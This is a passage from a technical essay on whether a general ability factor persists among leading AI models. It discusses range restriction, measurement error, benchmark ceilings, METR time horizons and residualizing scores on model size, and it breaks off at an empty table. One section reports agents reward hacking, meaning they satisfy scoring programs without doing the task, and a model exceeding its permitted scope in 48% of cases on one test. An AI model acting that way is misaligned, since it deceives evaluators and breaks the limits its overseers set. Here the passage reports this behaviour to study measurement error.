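Another check is specific variance, the variance that the general factor does not account for. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* explains that, under the theory of ability differentiation, this variance should be larger in the higher-ability group. In the earlier example, restriction of range left the standard deviation of the specific part at 8.9 points, so a standard deviation of 13 among the leaders would point to differentiation or noisier measurement.

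A researcher needs both the loadings and the specific variances. *Variations in cognitive abilities across the life course* describes British data on adults of different ages, in which the loadings for number sequences and subtraction were higher in older people. Their specific variances were also higher, so the share of variance that the general factor explained hardly changed with age.

**A loading that changes with the factor.** This test uses the whole sample without dividing it. The researcher adds a squared term to the one-factor model:

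score = λ₁g + λ₂g² + specific part

If a test score depends on the general factor g through the terms λ₁g + λ₂g², the effect of a small increase in g is λ₁ + 2λ₂g, so a negative λ₂ means g affects the score less at higher levels of g. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, fitted a model of this kind to 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. Of 34 squared terms, 26 were negative, six were indistinguishable from zero and two were positive.

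The effect is real but small in such data. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, a meta-analysis of 42,207 German children and adolescents, estimates λ₂ at −0.046, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to −0.028. The factor's effect on a score therefore falls by about 0.09 for each standard deviation increase in ability.

Suppose that models differentiated at the same rate as children, and that two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 in the full population, each with a loading of 0.89. The top 1% of models average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, where the loading would be about 0.65. Their range ratio is 0.31, so narrowing the range alone reduces the correlation between the benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.28, and adding differentiation reduces it to 0.17. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the ordinary children to whom the curve was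 fitted, but it suggests that differentiation of the human size would be a minor cause of weak correlations among frontier models.

An effect this small is also hard to detect. Bardach and colleagues cite a power analysis estimating that a study needs at least 1,450 people to have an 80% chance of finding it. Ilić and Gignac had 591 models, and the leaderboard that Haznitrama and colleagues used had 156. Only a much stronger effect would probably show up in samples like these.

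The squared term also depends on the scale of the scores. Stretching or compressing the top of the scale changes λ₂ even when the test-takers haven't changed. Korneev and colleagues fitted factor models with changing loadings and specific variances to the scores of about 11,000 recruits to Russian military schools and to three simulated datasets. Only one simulation contained true differentiation. In the other two, the same skew came from selecting able respondents or from an uneven mix of easy and hard tasks. The method could not clearly distinguish the three simulations.

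Sorjonen and Melin simulated another cause of false positives. They gave 10,000 virtual people test scores with fixed loadings, then multiplied each person's scores by a random number between 0 and 1 to represent illness or low motivation. When most of these numbers were close to 1 and a few were much lower, the data met all the modern criteria for differentiation in 81% of 1,000 runs. Something similar could happen with AI models, since the wrong prompt format or a faulty test setup can lower one model's scores on many benchmarks at once.

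Sorting by a variable outside the score table avoids the trade-off that sorting by total score creates. Fogarty and Stankov came close to this in their second study, where they sorted people by a battery of 21 other tests before correlating the four speed tests. For models, the natural choices are parameter count and release date, provided that these affect the scores only through the general factor. The groups must also have a similar spread in general ability, because a narrower spread lowers the correlations, as it does in the top twentieth. Facon's lower groups had 8 to 17% more score variance than his higher groups, which should have raised their correlations slightly, but he still found no consistent difference.

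### How far the human evidence applies to AI models

Detterman's explanation of the law applies fairly easily to language models. He proposed that some mental processes are central, so that a weakness in one of them limits performance on every task. People with intact central processes differ mainly in more specialized processes. A model that can't follow instructions will fail nearly every task, whatever else it has learned. Once all models can follow instructions, their scores depend on other differences. Leading models passed that point long ago, so this mechanism predicts little further change among them.

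The psychologist Arthur Jensen compared the general factor to money, which the poor spend on necessities and the rich can invest in many things. On this view, people with more general ability learn faster and invest in more areas, so they develop more specialized skills. Bardach and colleagues' results fit part of this view. Between kindergarten and fifth grade, the loading of mathematics on the general factor stayed between 0.84 and 0.89, while its loading on a separate mathematics factor rose from about zero to 0.41 in fourth grade. Schooling seems to have added differences specific to mathematics without weakening the link to general ability.

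Models differ from children in that developers build them to do well on tests like these, often choosing training data and practice tasks with particular benchmarks in mind. If one company concentrates on agentic coding and another on science, specific variances will grow among their models while the raw loadings stay the same. An analyst would see differentiation at the top, but it would come from the companies' priorities rather than the models' level of ability. Conversely, if all developers trained for the same popular benchmarks, those scores would rise together and correlate more strongly than general ability alone would make them.

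Models also allow a comparison that is difficult with people, because smaller and cheaper models usually match the capability of today's frontier models within a year or two. If high ability itself weakens the correlations between skills, later models that reach the same level should show equally weak correlations, whoever made them. If developers' choices are responsible, the correlations should differ between companies and change as their priorities change, and they should also be weak among less capable models whose makers specialize.

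## Ceilings, noise and small samples among top models

Comparing the structure of skills between companies, or between earlier and later models, requires scores accurate enough to separate nearly equal models, which current benchmarks often do not provide. Random error in the scores, benchmarks that have become too easy, and samples of only ten or so models can each make correlations among the top models come out near zero, even if a general factor still produces most of the true differences between them.

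### Measurement error

A benchmark score is the model's true score, the average it would reach over endless repetitions of the test, plus an error. Reliability is the share of a score's variance in a given sample that is true difference. Errors on two benchmarks are usually unrelated, so they widen the spread of the scores without adding to what the scores have in common. Spearman worked out the consequence in 1904:

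observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of a benchmark's 500 tasks, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. In a mixed sample where true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true variance is 400 and the error variance is 3.2, so the reliability is 0.99. Among leaders whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true variance is 4 and the reliability falls to 4 / 7.2, or 0.56. If the true scores on two such tests correlate at 0.80 in both groups, the observed correlation is 0.79 in the mixed sample and 0.44 among the leaders.

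The figure of 1.8 points is an upper estimate, because it includes chance in which 500 tasks were chosen for the benchmark. All models take the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers every score but has much less effect on the comparison between models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed third varies between runs, so the run-to-run variance is at most a third of what the simple calculation gives. If the 500-task benchmark behaved the same way, its reliability among the leaders would be 0.79 instead of 0.56, and the observed correlation would be 0.63.

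Repeating the test reduces this error further. METR runs each task six times, which divides the run-to-run variance by six. Repetition does not remove the advantage a model gets if it happens to suit the particular tasks in the set. That advantage is a real difference in skill at these 500 tasks, but it counts as error if the score is meant to measure programming skill in general.

The range-ratio formula already accounts for measurement error, which belongs to the specific part of each score, as long as the error is equally large in the wide and narrow samples. Using the formula to predict the correlation among the leaders and then lowering the prediction for unreliability counts the same error twice. A separate adjustment makes sense only when the error is larger among the leaders.

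Analysts can also reverse Spearman's formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This turns 0.44 back into 0.80. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of reliability. With reliabilities of 0.56, an observed correlation of 0.60 would become 1.08, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

The formula also assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. Errors on agentic benchmarks may be related because the model works through a harness, the software that passes it the task, runs its commands and returns the results. In January 2026 METR compared its old harness, Vivaria, with a newer one, Inspect, on the same tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. If two agentic benchmarks both used Vivaria, GPT-4o and o3 would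 score a little too high on each, and the benchmarks would correlate more strongly for a reason unrelated to ability. Exam benchmarks don't use a harness and would not share this effect, so an analyst could mistake it for a separate agentic factor.

### Ceilings

When a model solves nearly every task, a better model has little room to score higher. The table shows six invented models taking a benchmark of 500 tasks. They are equally spaced in ability, and each step up multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 2.7.

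| Model | Score | Lead over the previous model | Chance error of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | | |
| 2 | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 6 | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |

The first three models are spread as widely in ability as the last three, but the standard deviation of scores is 19 points in the first group and 2 points in the second. Chance error also shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the leads, so the second model's lead is nearly eight times its chance error and the sixth model's lead is less than twice its chance error.

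A ceiling affects only the benchmarks that have become easy. One step in ability adds 23 points at the start of the table and one point at the end, so this benchmark's raw loading would fall sharply among the leading models, while those of harder benchmarks would not. An analyst could easily mistake this uneven drop for differentiation.

METR's task suite reached its ceiling in 2026. METR reports each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds where it crosses 50%. The January 2026 version of the suite had 228 tasks. Only 31 of these would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

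Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on this suite, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The next version, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it was really hard to tell capability levels apart in this range. METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

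The intervals widen because a model that solves most of the long tasks has few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50%. The shape of the curve then depends on the short tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this with Opus 4.6, which sometimes failed very short tasks. When the analysis counted every task under 15 minutes as solved, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

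Ceilings affect other test suites too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* uses 37 benchmarks to test what a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored at least 98% on 10 of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Because so many of Astra's scores are near the maximum, the estimate of its time horizon on such tasks ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

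In November 2026, METR published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new suite has longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The longer tasks raise the ceiling, but most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

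The update also includes a few tasks that require judgment, and some of these have the opposite problem, a floor. In one, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's staff graded. A year earlier, every model had scored "clearly below the bar", and identical scores can't correlate with anything. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", so this task may begin to separate the top models as other tests stop doing so.

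### How little ten models can show

Even if scores had no measurement error, a correlation estimated from a small sample would be very uncertain. Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation coefficient, has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86. With 30 models it runs from 0.17 to 0.73, and with 100 from 0.34 to 0.63.

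It is very hard to tell from a single pair of benchmarks whether a weak correlation among top models comes from restriction of range or from independent specializations. If benchmarks correlate at 0.80 among all models, the range-ratio formula predicts a correlation of 0.26 among roughly the top 1%, while completely independent specializations would produce a correlation of zero. An analyst would need about 114 models for an 80% chance of telling 0.26 from zero, and far fewer frontier models exist at any one time.

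A table of scores on many benchmarks is more informative than one pair of benchmarks. Ten benchmarks give 45 correlations, and much of the chance variation cancels in their average. If the benchmarks were independent, ten models would give an average within about 0.1 of zero 95% of the time, so an observed average of 0.26 would be good evidence of a shared factor. The size of the correlation would still be uncertain, with an interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.59 if all pairs have the same true correlation. A study with only two or three agentic benchmarks loses most of this advantage.

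The share of variance captured by the first principal component is a poor guide to whether a general factor exists in samples this small. In a table of random numbers with ten rows and ten columns, that share is about a third. The range-ratio formula predicts 34% for ten benchmarks among the top 1%, so a real but narrowed general factor would have about the same share as noise, though a different average correlation between benchmarks. With ten models, parallel analysis may therefore reject a factor that exists.

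Many leaderboards list the same model several times, once for each effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. This makes the sample look larger than it is. The rows for one model share the same training and most of the same strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent. If ten rows come from four distinct models, the effective sample is closer to four than to ten. With four models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from −0.89 to 0.99.

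Effort settings can also create correlations between benchmarks. If extra reasoning raises a model's scores on most benchmarks, those scores rise and fall together across the model's rows because of computing time, and the general factor looks stronger than the differences between models justify. The choice of setting can also determine whether the leaders' scores differ. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but at a lower setting "everyone is tied at 62", as the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Keeping one row for each base model avoids repeated cases, but the analyst must still choose comparable settings.

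### How large the errors in agentic scores are

METR's time horizon estimates for the best models depend on many analysis choices that could reasonably have been made differently. METR examined several of these choices in March 2026, when Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon on its list.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
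| Use a different curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15% |
| Correct for error in the human times | Leading models fall by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these, often a factor of two in either direction. But an error affects correlations only if it changes the models' relative positions. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the correlation between horizon and scores on any other benchmark.

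Some of the largest errors may affect all models about equally and so do little to weaken correlations. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with company data on real work. Models at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and those at OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The chart-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. This gap is a serious problem for forecasts, but it would weaken correlations only if it varied from model to model.

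A reply on METR's behalf to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* uses similar reasoning. It attributes the wide intervals largely to uncertainty about the task suite, which all the models share, and concludes that differences between models are generally significant.

METR's data support this only in part. When it moved to the new suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, so Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 2.1 to 1.5 times GPT-5's. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but changed most models' horizons by no more than 5 to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, which consists of five machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained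 on the tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 does particularly well at optimization in general. A real specialization in a few tasks can therefore raise a model's overall horizon.

Comparing harnesses gives a rough lower estimate of the error between models. METR estimated horizons for five models, from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, with both Vivaria and Inspect. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal distances, the two sets correlate at 0.99, because the horizons range from a few minutes to almost five hours. The disagreements imply an error of about 20% in each estimate. If the true horizons of a group of leaders differ by a typical factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale), an error of 20% gives a reliability of 0.82 among them. If the full interval for Mythos Preview were independent error, the reliability would be only 0.42. A true correlation of 0.80 with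 an error-free benchmark would then be observed as 0.52 to 0.72, depending on the reliability. The 20% figure rests on only five models, and it is probably too low for the newest models because nearly all five were well below the ceiling.

Time horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability in a wide sample. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Older models with horizons in the lower range can look far apart when their abilities differ little. Measuring the spread of ability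 by horizons would then exaggerate how much narrower the range is among the leading models.

Cheating causes much larger errors for some models than for others. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. In June 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to about 16 months of progress at the doubling rate Faisal reports.

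The rule for cheating can change a ranking because models differ in how readily they break rules. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This is OpenAI's own test, and exceeding a scope is not the same as deceiving a scoring program. But if models that do one also tend to do the other, a lenient rule would raise Sol's horizon greatly and leave Astra's almost unchanged, whatever their abilities.

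The harness can matter almost as much. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model can explore and solve unfamiliar interactive environments. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is used for every company's models. It scored 99.9%, effectively the ceiling, on a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The gap of 37 points is about 20 times the chance error of the 500-task benchmark. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. A table of each company's best scores would mix differences between harnesses with differences between models.

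## Removing model size and release date from the scores

Analyzing only the leading models leaves a small sample and noisy scores. Residualizing avoids this by keeping every model. The analyst predicts each score from the model's size or release date, subtracts the prediction and studies the remainder. If the remainders are still positively correlated across benchmarks, models of the same size or age must differ in something general. But "size" has several meanings, and developers of the leading models keep most of the relevant figures secret.

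### What counts as similar scale

Parameter count is the oldest measure of model size, and it is public for open models. It has become harder to interpret because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each word they produce. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each word. Newer models also achieve more with the same number of parameters. The research institute Epoch AI has an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The Qwen model, released in April 2026, has 145 points on it, while Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, has 112 points with five times as many parameters.

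Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, does not put the leading models in order of score either. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 has 150 points on the index and GPT-4.5 has 138.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how OpenAI allocated compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training. New post-training methods then taught models to reason before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of ten without losing performance. A model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training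 could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. Two models with equal training compute may therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it.

Total training compute is also hard to define. Epoch AI counted only the final training run. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once the experiments behind it are included. If a large model writes practice material for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

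Most figures for closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private, are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* grades each estimate by its precision. It grades the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as "Speculative", and the accompanying note gives a probable range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, a fourfold difference.

Even less is known about the models of 2026. In the middle of that year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some later models probably used more. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its flagship on 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days. Converting this to FLOP would require knowing the type of processor and the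 share of its top speed that training achieved.

Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* instead uses the memory and speed of AI hardware to estimate about 10 trillion parameters and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 flagship. Nesov says only that particular models "probably" or "possibly" match these figures. Epoch AI has also begun to estimate how much compute five large developers use, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but its estimates are for whole companies.

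The compute a model uses to answer adds another difficulty, because it changes with the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists each model at five effort settings. Both score 53 at their highest setting. At their lowest, an average task costs $0.82 with Astra and $2.37 with Fable 5.1.

Release date is public for almost every model and exact to the day, so analysts who want to include the leading closed models usually adjust for date instead of size. Date is a proxy for compute, better methods and better data together, but adjusting for it does not hold size constant. On 18 September 2024, Alibaba released six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They score between 87 and 119 points on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, so the gap between the lowest and highest scores equals more than two years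 of frontier progress. Adjusting for date therefore leaves much of the effect of size in a table that includes small models.

### Partial correlation

The calculation is the same whichever measure the analyst chooses. The analyst fits a line that predicts each benchmark's scores from size, usually the logarithm of the parameter count, and subtracts the predicted scores from the actual ones. The correlation between two benchmarks' residuals is their partial correlation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), which applies this method to a different problem, converts the variables to ranks before fitting the line when computing rank correlations.

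A formula gives the same result without computing any residuals. If two benchmarks correlate at r₁₂ with each other, and at r₁ and r₂ with size, then

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is (0.80 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.31 / 0.51, or about 0.61. If they correlated with each other at only 0.49, size would account for the whole correlation, and the partial correlation would be zero.

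Removing size narrows the range of the general factor, as selection does. Suppose that size affects the scores only through the factor, and that both benchmarks load on it at 0.89. The factor must then correlate with size at 0.70 / 0.89, or 0.78, so size explains 61% of its variance. The remaining 39% gives a range ratio of √0.39, or 0.62. With that ratio, the range-ratio formula reduces the correlation between the benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.61, the same value as before.

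Removing size from this table therefore weakens the correlations about as much as keeping only the top half of the models, where the range ratio is 0.60. To weaken them as much as keeping only the top twentieth, size would have to explain 86% of the variance in the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor's correlation with size was 0.54, so size explained about 29% of the variance. On the same assumptions, removing size would lower their mean correlation from 0.73 to about 0.66.

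The question an analysis answers depends on which variable the analyst removes. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes each model's score on the kind of data it was trained on, to find out whether models that do unexpectedly well on one unfamiliar test also do so on another. Subtracting the general factor itself removes too much. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), subtracting the first principal component from scores on five benchmarks left an average correlation of −0.24 between them, almost exactly the −0.25 that arithmetic alone produces with five.

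### Kearns's test on open models

Kearns ran the most detailed test of whether the general factor is only a stand-in for size. He used a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac had used. It covered 4,576 open models, from under 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters, and he dropped the 181 with incomplete results. The scores come from 19 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them. All the tasks were multiple choice, and none were agentic. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025, partly because its benchmarks did not measure agentic skill.

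Kearns's 4,395 rows are less informative than the same number of distinct models would be. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, he did not remove near-copies, so many of the rows probably come from slightly altered versions of the same models.

He first fitted a scaling law to each subtask, a curve that predicts the score from the parameter count n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the score from random guessing, β sets the size at which scores begin to climb, and α sets how steeply they climb. The share of variance the curves explained ranged from 12%, on a logic puzzle about who is lying, to 52%, on a task about humorous misspellings of names.

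Kearns then correlated the residuals. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance in 19 standardized scores. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the adjustment and six after it.

Under the range-ratio formula, the drop from 0.64 to 0.48 implies a range ratio of 0.72, so model size would have to explain 48% of the general factor's variance. When Kearns fitted five factors to the raw scores, size explained 47% of the variance in the largest factor. This close match is what one would expect if size raised scores mainly through a general factor, though it may be partly luck because the formula assumes a single factor and equal loadings.

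Kearns nevertheless concluded that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. He based this on a comparison of four factor models, each with five factors. Two use the raw scores, and two use transformed scores, which stretch the ends of the scale, near guessing and near perfection, so that scores can rise in a straight line with the factors. Within each pair, one model uses the logarithm of the parameter count to predict the factors and the other leaves size out. Kearns calls the model with both transformed scores and parameter count the structured capabilities model.

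| Scores | Size in the model | RMSEA | Largest factors' shares of the common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | no | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | yes | 0.089 | not given |
| Transformed | no | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor, which explains 72% of the variance in the first row, is gone by the last row because the transformation changed the scale of the scores. In the third row, the transformation alone produces the same three factors as in the last row, in almost the same proportions, so adding size barely changes them. The factor's disappearance therefore doesn't support Kearns's claim that including size exposes it as illusory.

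The three factors also do not rule out a general factor. Size explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each, which would by itself make them correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5. Kearns's models allow the factors to correlate, so a general factor may still be present in those correlations, as it was in Burnell and colleagues' study.

The three factors may also reflect task difficulty as much as kinds of skill. Scores on the first factor rise with size among small models, and it loads on counting and simple parsing. The third factor appears mostly in the largest models and loads on tasks with many steps, such as tracking swapped objects.

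Including size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh how likely a model makes the data against its number of parameters. For the transformed scores, the Akaike criterion fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). The other fit indices, including RMSEA, became slightly worse. The improved criteria are evidence that size helps predict the factors, as the scaling laws had already shown, but not that the factors reflect only size.

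### Predicting unseen subtasks

Kearns's second experiment provides better evidence on that point. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to relate it to those capabilities, and predicted the highest 20%. He compared his model with one that uses only size and one that uses principal components, following a method other researchers published in 2024.

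| Method | Average squared error, lower 80% | Average squared error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

When size alone is used to predict an unseen subtask, its error on the top scores is three times that of Kearns's own model, which uses the other scores. The two should predict about equally well if the general factor were only a stand-in for size. Some of the advantage of Kearns's model may come from the narrower factors, but an AI model's results on other puzzles clearly carry a lot of information that its parameter count does not.

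The difference between the two better methods is much less certain. Kearns's model had the lower error on the top scores in 12 of the 19 subtasks, but one subtask, about the order of events in a day, accounts for 70% of the gap in average error. Kearns reports that the difference is not significant (p = 0.64), but his test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although both come from the same subtasks. Comparing them subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is also not significant.

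### Why this is not a test of frontier models

Residualizing scores on size or date assumes that one curve describes its effect at every level. Kearns's S-shaped curves cannot level off in the middle and then rise again, as the general factor did with increasing size in Ilić and Gignac's sample. Release date has the same problem. The frontier of Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A straight line through the whole period would be too high in the middle and too low at the end. The newest models would then have positive residuals on many benchmarks, and those residuals would correlate only because the analyst had fitted the wrong curve.

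Errors in the measure of size have a similar effect. Suppose that only half the variance in the estimates of training compute reflects true differences. In the example where the partial correlation was 0.61, the benchmarks' correlations with estimated size would fall from 0.70 to 0.49, and the partial correlation would rise to 0.74. The analyst would have removed too little of the effect of size, so the remaining general factor would look stronger than it should. Among leading models, true compute may differ by less than the fourfold range of estimates for Claude Opus 4, so the differences between their estimates could be mostly error.

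Residualizing can also remove too much. If a developer makes a model larger and it improves at everything, the improvement is real general ability, and subtracting the effect of size discards it. Age predicts vocabulary well among schoolchildren, but a large vocabulary is not just a proxy for age. Kearns treats size as a cause of capabilities, although he says his data cannot establish causes. A factor that size helps to produce will correlate with size even if the factor is real.

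Small models also stay in the sample. A 7-billion-parameter model that does well for its size counts as much as a flagship that does, and small models greatly outnumber flagships on an open leaderboard. Kearns's 0.48 therefore probably reflects mostly whether good small models are good at many kinds of puzzle. Some small models are the work of amateurs and fail at nearly everything, which flagships rarely do, and these failures strengthen the correlations.

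Removing size narrows the range much less than choosing frontier models does. The range ratio in Kearns's data was about 0.72, compared with 0.37 for the top 5% of a bell curve. At 0.37, his original correlation of 0.64 would fall to about 0.20 by the range-ratio formula, even if the structure of abilities is the same at every level.

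## Factor structure among models released close together

Comparing only models released within the same few months avoids the need to fit a curve to the effect of time. It also leaves out most of the differences in general ability, so correlations should be weaker even if the structure of abilities stays the same.

### Correlations across years of releases

Epoch AI correlates the benchmarks it tracks in pairs, using ranks because many of the relationships are curved. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI uses this small gap to help justify putting every benchmark on the single scale of its index. The web page gives 17 benchmarks in one place and 15 in another, and one sentence swaps the 0.79 and the 0.68. The Epoch AI newsletter gives 15 benchmarks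 and the higher correlation for pairs in the same category, which is almost certainly right.

A pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to count, so the median is worth much more than any single pair.

Epoch AI also warns that the range of release dates affects the results. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough that their ranking can vary between benchmarks. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, a wide time range helps explain the high correlations of METR's time horizons and of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though current models differ on both.

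The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 would also grow in a narrower sample. If the two figures are treated as ordinary correlations, a general factor explains 68% of each benchmark's variance and a category factor explains another 11%. Among the top twentieth of models, where the range ratio is 0.37, the correlation would fall to 0.23 between categories and 0.49 within them. Mathematics and coding would then look like fairly separate skills, even though the category factors had not changed.

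### Krakauer's four periods

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for such changes over time in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025, mostly from developers' own reports. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers no longer report the older ones. Only 22 models have scores on all four benchmarks in his main comparison: MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). He divided these 22 models into four periods.

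| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First-component share | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
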